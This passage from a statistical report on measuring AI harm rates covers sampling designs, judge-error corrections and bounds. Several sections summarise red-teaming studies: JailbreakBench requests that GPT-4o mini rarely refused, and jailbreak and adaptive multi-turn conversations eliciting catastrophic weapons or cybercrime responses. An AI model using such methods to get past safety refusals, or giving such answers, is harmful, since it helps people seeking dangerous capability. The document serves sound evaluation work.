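An evaluator who wants the average for a population should therefore use the budget to test new prompts. With 100 prompts, even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error from 1.09 to 1.00. The last column applies when the evaluator is interested only in the prompts on the list, as when a developer checks a new model version against a fixed set of known attacks. The first term of the formula then disappears.

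With one run per prompt, the evaluator cannot separate the two parts of the variance. Two runs per prompt are enough to separate them, and they raise the standard error only from 0.54 to 0.63.

New prompts can also be expensive, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs $c$ times as much as a run, the best number of runs per prompt is

$$k=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{\tau^2}}$$

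In the example, ten runs per prompt is the best choice if a prompt costs about 50 times as much as a run.

A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 outputs from the 100-prompt design as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.54 points, half the correct figure. Runs of the same prompt have a correlation of $\tau^2/(\mu(1-\mu))$, which is 0.34 here. By the formula for grouped runs given earlier, the 1,000 outputs therefore carry about as much information as 244 independent ones.

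The number of prompts matters even more when no output is harmful. If the evaluator ran 1,000 randomly drawn prompts once each, every run had the same probability $\mu$ of being harmful, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on $\mu$ is 0.3%. With 100 prompts run ten times each, the guaranteed limit rises to 3.0%, because each prompt might produce harmful output either always or never, in which case nine of its ten runs add no information.

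### Prompts that come in families

Many test sets contain groups of related prompts rather than independent draws from a population. An author may translate one request into ten languages, or put fifty requests into the same template. If the model mishandles one prompt in a group, it will probably mishandle others.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Let $s_i$ be the score of prompt $i$, $\bar s$ the average over all $n$ prompts, and $c$ a family. Then, in a large sample,

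$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each family and then squares the total, so unrelated deviations largely cancel and deviations in the same direction accumulate. The evaluator can also treat the repeated runs of one prompt as a family, which gives the correct error for the 100-prompt design without a separate estimate of $\tau$.

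Miller computed the clustered and ordinary errors on results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The threefold difference on DROP came from related questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements these methods, wrongly attributes it to repeated sampling of the same item.

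Clustered standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, so they need many families. They can fail badly when harms are rare. If all the harmful outputs come from one family, the calculated standard error depends on that family alone, and if there are no harmful outputs, it is zero.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. This changes the behaviour under study and can move variance from the within-prompt part, which more runs would reduce, to the between-prompt part. In the example with one bad prompt in twelve, even the bad prompts are harmless in 64% of runs, so a model that always gave its more probable verdict would never be harmful, and the measured average would fall from 3% to zero.

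### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained. For harm rates, these correspond to the last and middle columns of the table of designs, respectively.

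NIST researchers tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The usual method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get a standard error. Its intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, because they included the variation between questions. They were valid for generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions too, though running each question more times made them narrower. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without enough evidence that they differ on similar questions.

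Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_j$ and on how easy the question is, $b_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_j+b_i,\qquad b_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, so the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1. The $b_i$ are "random effects", meaning the analyst treats them as draws from one distribution.

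The fitted model also separates the variance between runs of the same question from the variance between questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and one with logical arguments to check. Their results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question. The estimated question difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, so an evaluator who sorts harmful requests into easy and hard ones by judgement should check the sorting against data.

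Mixed models need more care with harm rates, because the assumption of a bell curve matters most where there are fewest data. Suppose the log-odds of harm follow a bell curve across prompts with mean −7 and standard deviation 3. The median prompt has a harm rate of 0.09%, but the average harm rate is 2.3%, and about half of that average comes from the worst 2% of prompts. A test of 100 prompts would contain about two of these, so the estimated average depends heavily on whether the bell curve describes prompts that the evaluator has hardly sampled. A worse error is to convert the mean log-odds back into a probability and report 0.09% as the average, which understates it by a factor of 25.

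### Partial pooling

An evaluator with many prompts can estimate each prompt's rate separately or assume that all the prompts have the same rate. Partial pooling, which HIP-LLM applies to subdomains, is a compromise between the two. It moves each prompt's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the prompt has few runs or the group's rates are close together.

Suppose harm rates across prompts average 3% and follow a Beta distribution. If their standard deviation is 1 point, partial pooling raises the estimate for prompt B, which had no harmful output in 100 runs, from 0% to 2.2%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate rises only to 0.06%, because rates near zero are then common. Prompt A's estimate stays at about 3% in both cases. The standard deviation matters more for a prompt that gave 3 harmful outputs in only 10 runs, whose estimate is 3.9% with the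 narrow distribution and 26% with the wide one. An evaluator who underestimates the spread will overlook the most dangerous prompts, so the spread has to be estimated from the data.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies partial pooling to evaluations with several levels, such as questions within subjects within domains. It is intended partly for costly agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

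In one example, Luettgau and colleagues use GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks had success rates of either 0 or 100%. A statistical model that gives all tasks of one type the same success rate cannot reproduce this pattern, so they switched to a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own rate. Harm rates will probably need the same treatment, since many prompts almost never produce harm and a few often do.

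An evaluation can adopt a usage profile without anyone choosing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is 78%, because 84% of them are reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues call this an overestimate. Their own overall figure of roughly two-thirds lies midway between the two domains, but weighting the domains equally is also a choice. Neither figure describes the model's success rate in use unless people use it for coding and reasoning in the corresponding proportions.

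Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is unsafe because it treats a narrower credible interval that lies inside a wider one as evidence of equal performance. Suppose one model gives 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs and another gives none in 10. With a flat prior, the second model's interval runs from 0 to 24% and contains the first model's, but only because ten runs are so few. To support equivalence, an evaluator needs a narrow interval for the difference between the rates.

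*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses the same software and compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The paper also reports that methods which ignore the hierarchy give biased performance estimates. But when the bias comes from unequal numbers of questions, the estimates are biased only relative to the mix the evaluator meant to measure.

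### The average, the worst prompt and the number past a threshold

The rate for the worst prompt, or the number of prompts that exceed an acceptable rate, is sometimes more useful to a developer than the average. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) estimates all three from the same runs. It gives each prompt its own Beta prior and updates it with that prompt's results. It then draws one possible rate for every prompt from these posteriors, computes the average and the worst rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty about the average and the worst rate. For the number of prompts above the threshold, it uses an exact formula instead of simulation.

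They compared these posteriors with a single run per prompt in which the model always chose its most probable token. On 27 GAIA questions, an agent using GPT-5.4 nano passed 17 in the single run, but under the posterior, the most likely number of questions it would pass more than 90% of the time was 6. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts for comparing two models, one model won 41 comparisons in the single run, and the most likely number of prompts on which it would win more than 75% of the time was 23.

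These gaps exaggerate how misleading the single run was. A question with a 60% pass rate will usually pass in one run but is correctly excluded from the count of questions with pass rates above 90%, so the two numbers measure different things. The averages are a fairer comparison. On GAIA, the single run gave 63% and the posterior was centred on 54%. Some of that difference may come from the change in sampling settings.

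The results for the worst prompt matter more for safety. Kher and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench and instructed it to begin each answer compliantly. For 95 of the requests, the model refused in more than 95% of runs. Yet with 90% probability, there was at least one request that it refused less than 2% of the time, so someone making that request would get an answer on almost every attempt.

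The estimate for the worst prompt is reliable here because the model answered it. When no outputs are harmful, independent priors make the estimate far too pessimistic. Suppose 100 prompts each give prompt B's result, so that all 10,000 outputs are harmless. The median estimate for the worst harm rate among them is 4.8% with flat priors and still about 3.6% with Jeffreys priors. This happens because each posterior leaves a little probability on higher rates, and the estimate takes the largest of 100 such rates. Partial pooling would reduce this effect, because harmless outputs on each prompt would also lower the estimates for the others. Kher and colleagues name the assumption of a fixed set of independent prompts as a main limitation of their method.

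The posteriors also show where another run would be most informative. Let $\gamma_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$'s rate is below the threshold. The variance of the number of prompts above it is

$$\sum_i \gamma_i(1-\gamma_i)$$

A prompt contributes most to this sum when $\gamma_i$ is near one half, and hardly anything when it is near 0 or 1. Before each run, the algorithm calculates the expected reduction in the sum from one more result on each prompt, then runs the prompt with the largest.

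This method reached the same accuracy as running all prompts equally often, with 40% fewer runs on GAIA, 47% fewer on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks) and about half as many on MT-Bench. On JailbreakBench, it did not reduce the number of runs when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. When Kher and colleagues lowered the threshold to 80% or less, it needed 54% to 84% fewer runs.

The threshold matters because the model almost always refused nearly all of the requests. With a flat prior, it takes 13 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate is above 80%, and 58 to be equally sure that it is above 95%. At the lower threshold, the algorithm can soon stop testing these requests and concentrate on the few doubtful ones. Almost every request needs a long series of runs at the higher threshold, which leaves few runs to reallocate. Many harm evaluations would resemble the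 higher-threshold case, because acceptable harm rates are low and each prompt would need hundreds or thousands of harmless runs.

Adaptive sampling runs some prompts many more times than others, so the plain share of harmful outputs weights each prompt by how often it was run. The evaluator should instead average the prompts' estimated rates, using the weight intended for each prompt.

### A usage profile known only within limits

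Those weights should come from the usage profile. HIP-LLM takes a single profile as given, but an evaluator often knows each use's share only roughly, especially before release. A credal set of profiles can represent this uncertainty.

Suppose a model has a harm rate of 0.1% on everyday requests, 1% on requests about sensitive subjects and 10% on deliberate attempts at misuse. The evaluator believes that sensitive requests make up 10% to 30% of use and attempts at misuse 1% to 5%, with everyday requests making up the rest. If $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the shares of the second and third kinds, the overall harm rate is

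$$R=0.1\%\,(1-w_2-w_3)+1\%\,w_2+10\%\,w_3=0.1\%+0.9\%\,w_2+9.9\%\,w_3$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the rate is lowest when both shares are at their minimum and highest when both are at their maximum:

$$\underline R=0.1\%+0.9\%\times0.10+9.9\%\times0.01\approx0.29\%$$

$$\overline R=0.1\%+0.9\%\times0.30+9.9\%\times0.05\approx0.87\%$$

With more kinds of use or further constraints, this becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve. If the only constraints are limits on each share, the evaluator can solve it by hand. To find the upper rate, the evaluator sets every share to its minimum, then assigns the remaining use to the kind with the highest harm rate until it reaches its limit, then to the next highest, and so on until the shares add up to 100%.

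About two-thirds of the width of the range from 0.29% to 0.87% comes from uncertainty about the share of misuse, even though that share varies by only 4 percentage points, so it is the first thing to investigate. If the evaluator classifies a random sample of 1,000 logged requests and finds 30 attempts at misuse, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for their share is 2.0% to 4.3%, and the overall range narrows to between 0.39% and 0.79%. However, the logs cover only past use, and the mix may change when the model reaches new customers.

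The three harm rates are estimates too. If they came from 1,000 independent runs of each kind, with 1, 10 and 100 harmful outputs, their 95% intervals are 0.003% to 0.56%, 0.48% to 1.8%, and 8.2% to 12.0%. Combining the lower limits with the most favourable profile and the upper limits with the least favourable gives 0.13% to 1.5%. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the confidence in this combined range is guaranteed to be at least 85%. More runs would narrow the range, but never to less than the original 0.29% to 0.87%, because that spread comes only from uncertainty about the profile. Missing verdicts have the same effect on an identification bound.

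Everyday requests contribute the largest part of the increase at the upper end. Their harm rate is low, but they make up 65% of use under the worst profile, so a small error in that rate has a large effect. Additional test runs should therefore go to everyday requests, and further data collection on the profile should focus on misuse.

Two models can have overlapping ranges even when one is better under every profile. Suppose a second model has harm rates of 0.12%, 1% and 6%. Its overall rate lies between 0.27% and 0.68%, which overlaps the first model's range. But if both models would serve the same users, the evaluator should subtract their rates under each profile:

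$$R_1-R_2=-0.02\%+0.02\%\,w_2+4.02\%\,w_3$$

This difference ranges from 0.02 to 0.19 percentage points. The second model is less harmful overall for every mix in the set, even though it is slightly more harmful on everyday requests.

### Bounds that hold for a stated distribution

An evaluator can also write down a procedure that generates conversations and estimate the harm rate over everything it could generate, instead of dividing use into kinds. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for multi-turn conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, using a method called C3LLM. For each of 68 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they prepared 100 related queries and linked those with similar meanings. They then defined several ways to draw a sequence of queries. One picks queries at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak text, others follow the links between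 related queries, and another adapts to the model's refusals.

For each scenario and each way of drawing conversations, GPT-4o judged the responses in 50 sampled conversations. These judgments gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that a conversation contains a catastrophic response. Because every conversation is a fresh random draw, the interval applies to the whole distribution, including the many sequences that nobody ran.

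A certified interval holds only for the distribution that produced the sample. In the chemical and biological scenarios, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 was 55% to 82% with random queries and jailbreak texts, and 21% to 49% with adaptive conversations. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval was lower with random queries (3% to 21%) than with adaptive conversations (10% to 34%). The distribution that reveals the most harm in one model may therefore miss much of it in another.

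The lower bound of a 40% to 60% interval is a share of the probability, and when some sequences are more likely than others, a much smaller share of the sequences could account for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an interval implies that at least 40% of all possible sequences can produce a catastrophe, but this follows only if every sequence is equally likely.

Fifty conversations can show that a risk is high but not that it is low. Even if none of them is harmful, the interval extends to 7.1%, which was Nova Premier's upper limit in the cybercrime scenarios under two of the distributions.

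*BEAVER* (2025) uses a similar method to bound the share of risky prompts in a population. This is a version of the threshold count and does not give the average harm rate. *BEAVER* classifies each sampled prompt as risky or not by a deterministic calculation, then applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the share of risky prompts in the sample. For a distribution of adversarial prompts about privacy, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% were risky for each of five models.

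An evaluator who does not know which distribution attackers will follow can test several and treat them as the corners of a credal set. If real attacks are an unknown mixture of these distributions, the overall rate of harmful behavior lies between the lowest and highest of their rates. The set does not cover attackers who invent a new kind of conversation, or who search for a sequence that works and use it every time.

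## When the judge errs or cannot decide

The harm rate as defined so far is the share of outputs that the judge marks harmful, called the flagged rate from here on. Evaluators usually want to know the true harm rate, which is the share that careful human raters would mark harmful, but they use a language model as the judge because human raters are slow and expensive.

When a judge's flag rate differs from the true harm rate, more runs narrow the interval around the flag rate. Suppose prompt A's true harm rate is 1.1%, but the judge flags 3% of its outputs. After 100 runs with three flags, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes the true rate. After 10,000 runs with 300 flags, it is 2.7% to 3.4%, which excludes it.

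### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful output, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 seems good, but on 10,000 outputs it gives these results:

| True harm rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flagged rate |
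|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 19.6% |
| 1.1% | 102 | 198 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.0% |

At a true rate of 1.1%, two flags in three are false alarms, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 87 to 1. At 20%, the judge misses slightly more harmful outputs than it wrongly flags harmless ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true rate above which the flagged rate is too low and below which it is too high. For this judge it is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 16.7%. Most harm rates are far below that, so the flagged rate will usually be too high.

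The last two rows are almost impossible to tell apart. Even an evaluator who knew the specificity exactly would need about 100,000 runs before the difference between them reached two standard errors. If she believed the specificity was 0.981 when it was 0.980, a completely harmless prompt would appear to have a harm rate of 0.11%.

### Correcting for known error rates

Let $\theta$ be the true harm rate, $p$ the flagged rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Every flag is either a harmful output caught or a harmless one wrongly marked, so

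$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that a harmless prompt would produce, which leaves 3% − 2% = 1% for prompt A. Dividing by 0.88 gives a true harm rate of 1.1%.

Often the evaluator knows the error rates only as ranges, say a sensitivity of 0.80 to 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 to 0.99. The corrected rate rises with the specificity and falls with the sensitivity, so its extremes lie at opposite corners:

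$$\frac{0.03-0.03}{0.97+0.95-1}=0\%,\qquad \frac{0.03-0.01}{0.99+0.80-1}\approx2.5\%$$

Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. If the specificity were known to be 0.98, the range would be only 1.1% to 1.3%.

The range from 0% to 2.5% is calculated from a flagged rate of exactly 3%. With three flags in 100 runs, the flagged rate could be as high as 8.5%, and the same formula then gives an upper end of 9.5%. With 300 flags in 10,000 runs, the upper end is 3.0%. More runs with the same share flagged would bring the upper end closer to 2.5% but never below it.

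Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, also start from ranges for the judge's error rates, which they take from human labels as 75% credible intervals. They then look for the combination of harm rate and error rates within those ranges that makes the data most probable. In their tests, the estimate's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. The estimate is biased if the real error rates lie outside the ranges, and because it is a single figure, it doesn't show how much it depends on them.

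Prompt B had no flags, so the correction gives −2.3%. Rounding this up to zero would hide a sign that the judge's specificity on this prompt is probably higher than 0.98. With a specificity of 0.98, the judge would wrongly flag at least one of 100 harmless outputs 87% of the time. Its specificity could be higher here if the outputs are short, plain refusals.

Correcting the upper limit for prompt B requires only the judge's sensitivity, $q_1$. The flagged rate $p$ is at least $q_1\theta$, so the true rate $\theta$ is at most $p/q_1$. The one-sided limit of 3.0% becomes 3.3% if the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, and 3.7% if it catches 80%.

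### Adding the error of the human labels

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both the judge and human raters have marked. Its size limits the precision of the corrected rate. If the raters found $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless outputs, and the evaluator made $n$ runs, then approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

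The three terms in the numerator come from the runs, the harmless labels and the harmful labels. Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this formula after adding a few imaginary results to each count. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

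Suppose that, for prompt A, the judge passed 196 of 200 harmless outputs in the calibration set and flagged 45 of 50 harmful ones. The flagged rate stays at 3% throughout:

| Runs | Harmless labels | Harmful labels | 95% interval for the true harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 0% to 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 0% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 500 | 0% to 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.3% to 1.9% |

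After 10,000 runs, the main source of uncertainty is the judge's specificity, which is estimated from just four false alarms. Unlimited runs would lower the upper limit only from 3.1% to 3.0%. Labelling more harmless examples would help much more.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels, which here works out to about 14 harmless labels for each harmful one. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, and the two differ widely when harms are rare. With the true rate of 1.1%, the best ratio is about 41 to 1.

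### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Human raters label a random sample of the runs. Suppose they find 11 harmful outputs among 1,000, while the judge flags 30 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate on this sample is 1.9 percentage points too high. If it flags 3.0% of another 10,000 runs, the estimate of the true harm rate is 3.0% − 1.9% = 1.1%.

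A refined version, PPI++, lets the evaluator choose how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{runs}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the labelled sample that the raters found harmful, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's flagged rates on the unlabelled runs and on the labelled sample. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge, and $\lambda=1$ gives the basic method. The Rogan-Gladen correction, calibrated on the same random sample, is equivalent to setting $\lambda=1/(q_0+q_1-1)$.

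Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method and the best weight. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 further runs and the judge from the first table, their formulas give:

| Method | Weight $\lambda$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.34 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.31 | 0.29 points |
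| Basic prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.48 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.14 | 0.55 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. This is because the standard error grows as the weight moves away from its best value, as the table shows, and Rogan-Gladen's weight is always further away. But for a harm this rare, both methods are worse than using the 1,000 human labels alone. Even PPI++ cuts the standard error by only about 15%, because a judge whose flags are mostly false alarms provides little information.

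Even with unlimited runs, Rogan-Gladen would beat the human labels on prompt A only if the judge's specificity were at least 99.2%. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with common outcomes. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough for corrected verdicts to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

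Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled outputs are not a random sample. At a harm rate of 1.1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about 11 harmful ones, so evaluators may collect harmful examples from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that doing so biases prediction-powered inference but not Rogan-Gladen, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on the outputs being evaluated. But these rates may differ. If the collected examples are more blatant than the model's own harmful outputs, evaluators will overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

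Having people read the flagged outputs is often more efficient. With 300 flags in 10,000 runs, raters can check all 300, which removes every false alarm and leaves perhaps 102 harmful outputs. They can then read a random 1,000 of the 9,700 outputs that the judge passed. If they find one harmful output, the 95% interval for the harmful share of the passed outputs is 0.003% to 0.56%, or at most 54 outputs. Adding the 102 gives a range of 1.0% to 1.6% for all 10,000 outputs. This method requires 1,300 readings and no assumptions about the judge's error rates, but the range does not yet include the sampling error of the runs.

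### Reusing one calibration set for several models

Because labels are expensive, an evaluator may want to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can make a comparison less accurate than using the judge's raw verdicts. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large judging whether answers were correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared calibration, which uses the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true difference.

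Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model as a warning sign. A low value makes any correction unstable, and a difference between models means they should not share a calibration set. In the biology test, the values were 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. But the check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference between the two models' values included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between the models, which were almost equally accurate.

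This check is even less reliable when harms are rare. Suppose two models both have a true harm rate of 1%, but the judge's specificity is 0.98 for the first and 0.96 for the second, perhaps because the second discusses the dangerous subject at length before refusing. If the evaluator uses the first model's calibration for both, their corrected rates are 1.0% and 3.25%. Fiedler's measure is similar for the two models, at 0.88 and 0.86, so an evaluator relying on it could miss the error. The evaluator should instead compare the 2-point difference in specificity with the 1% harm rate.

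The same difficulty affects tests of whether a model is safe enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate, then lower the second limit to allow for sampling error. At a true rate of 1%, the judge from the first table would flag 2.88% of outputs. With 10,000 runs and the calibration set of 250 labels, the cutoff for passing drops to 1.2%. Even a harmless model would fail, because the judge flags 2% of its outputs. With 2,000 outputs labelled harmless, the cutoff is 2.3%, and a harmless model would almost always pass.

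Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and the answers of a small chat model. It did better than using human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did even better. Their main simulation set the limit on the failure rate at 25%, far higher than would be acceptable in most harm evaluations, and they warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

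### Outputs that nobody can settle

These corrections assume that human raters can tell whether an output is harmful. Sometimes they can't, for example when the danger of a recipe depends on a chemical detail that no one has checked. If 3 of prompt A's 100 outputs are harmful, 92 are harmless and 5 are unsettled, Manski's identification bounds put the harmful share between 3% and 8%. More runs of the same kind don't narrow these bounds.

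More runs shrink the sampling error around the bounds. The evaluator can include this error by taking the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the harmful count and the upper limit for the harmful and unsettled counts combined. The resulting interval is 0.6% to 15.2% for 3 harmful and 5 unsettled outputs in 100 runs, and 2.7% to 8.5% for 300 harmful and 500 unsettled outputs in 10,000 runs.

Evaluators can narrow the bounds by settling some of the outputs. If a chemist finds that two of the five recipes wouldn't work, the range shrinks to between 3% and 6%. Evaluators can also assume that at most half of the original five unsettled outputs are harmful, which gives an upper bound of 5.5%, but they have to defend that assumption.

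For safety claims, the unsettled share matters most when no output is known to be harmful. If 5 of prompt B's outputs were unsettled and the other 95 harmless, the harmful share would lie between 0% and 5%. An evaluator who dropped the five would report 0%. No number of runs can support an upper limit of 1% on the harmful share while more than 1% of the outputs remain unsettled.

### When people disagree about what counts as harm

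Raters may also have all the facts and still disagree, or one rater may find either answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call the second situation rating indeterminacy. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

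Forcing raters to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" hides which outputs they think could reasonably be called either. Suppose raters call 3% of outputs harmful when they have to choose. They might be certain that the other 97% are harmless, or they might lean towards "harmless" for another 5% but think "harmful" would also be reasonable. The forced choices are identical, but the share of outputs that could reasonably count as harmful is 3% in the first case and 8% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters how to resolve such cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option for outputs where both answers are reasonable.

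This affects which judge an evaluator chooses. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, and nine commercial models as judges. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on toxicity and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets.

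The size of these effects is uncertain because Guerdan and colleagues had no human response sets for the tasks. They simulated them by varying how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. When they measured this rate for the judge models, it varied widely, from 10% to 53% on one task about fluent writing.

Clearer instructions can resolve indeterminacy, but people may still apply different standards. Suppose three groups of raters read prompt A's 100 outputs. The first counts only working instructions for causing harm and finds 1 harmful output, the second also counts partial instructions and finds 3, and the third also counts encouragement and finds 8. The evaluator should report 1%, 3% and 8%, each with its definition and its own confidence interval. These rates use different definitions of harm, so the range from 1% to 8% shouldn't be read as containing one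 unknown true rate.

The average of the three rates is 4%, which is not the rate under any of the definitions and would change if the third group had more raters. An average over a representative sample of users is still the right number if the evaluator wants to know how likely a randomly chosen user is to find an output harmful. But it is a poor guide to whether the model gives out working instructions, and it can be low even when the rate for a small group is high.

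As with usage profiles, the evaluator should compare two models under each definition in turn, not by whether their ranges overlap.

*Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) proposes a safety evaluation that reports expected harm separately for each group of stakeholders, along with a disagreement index, the variance of those figures across groups. If the groups' rates were 1%, 3% and 8%, the corresponding standard deviation would be 2.9 percentage points. But groups in this evaluation can also differ in the prompts they send and the sampling settings they use, so the index may be high because one group makes riskier requests, even if everyone agrees on what is harmful.

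Long tested the proposal on artificial data with a known answer and on an open language model with two public sets of prompts. The tests show that the calculation can be done, and choosing settings adaptively reduced the number of evaluations by 30% to 40%. The three stakeholder groups in the second test were simulated, so the results provide no evidence about how much real groups disagree.

### Finding out which problem it is

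A single disagreement between a judge and a rater could have any of these causes. The evaluator can narrow them down with a few checks on a sample of outputs:

| What the evaluator sees | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters clear many flagged outputs | False alarms | Check every flag, or correct with the specificity |
| Raters find harm in outputs that the judge passed | Misses | Estimate the share missed from a random sample |
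| The judge's errors are more frequent on one model | Unequal error rates | Label outputs from each model separately |
| The judge changes its verdict on the same output | An inconsistent judge | Take the majority of several verdicts, then calibrate |
| Raters say that they lack the facts | Unsettled outputs | Report bounds and ask an expert |
| A rater accepts both answers | Vague instructions | Define the borderline cases or add "maybe" |
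| Groups still differ after the instructions are clarified | Different standards | Report one rate per definition |

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judge models often gave different scores to the same text in different runs. Running the judge several times on each text is an easy way to detect this inconsistency, but it won't reveal mistakes the judge makes every time, so the evaluator still needs human labels.

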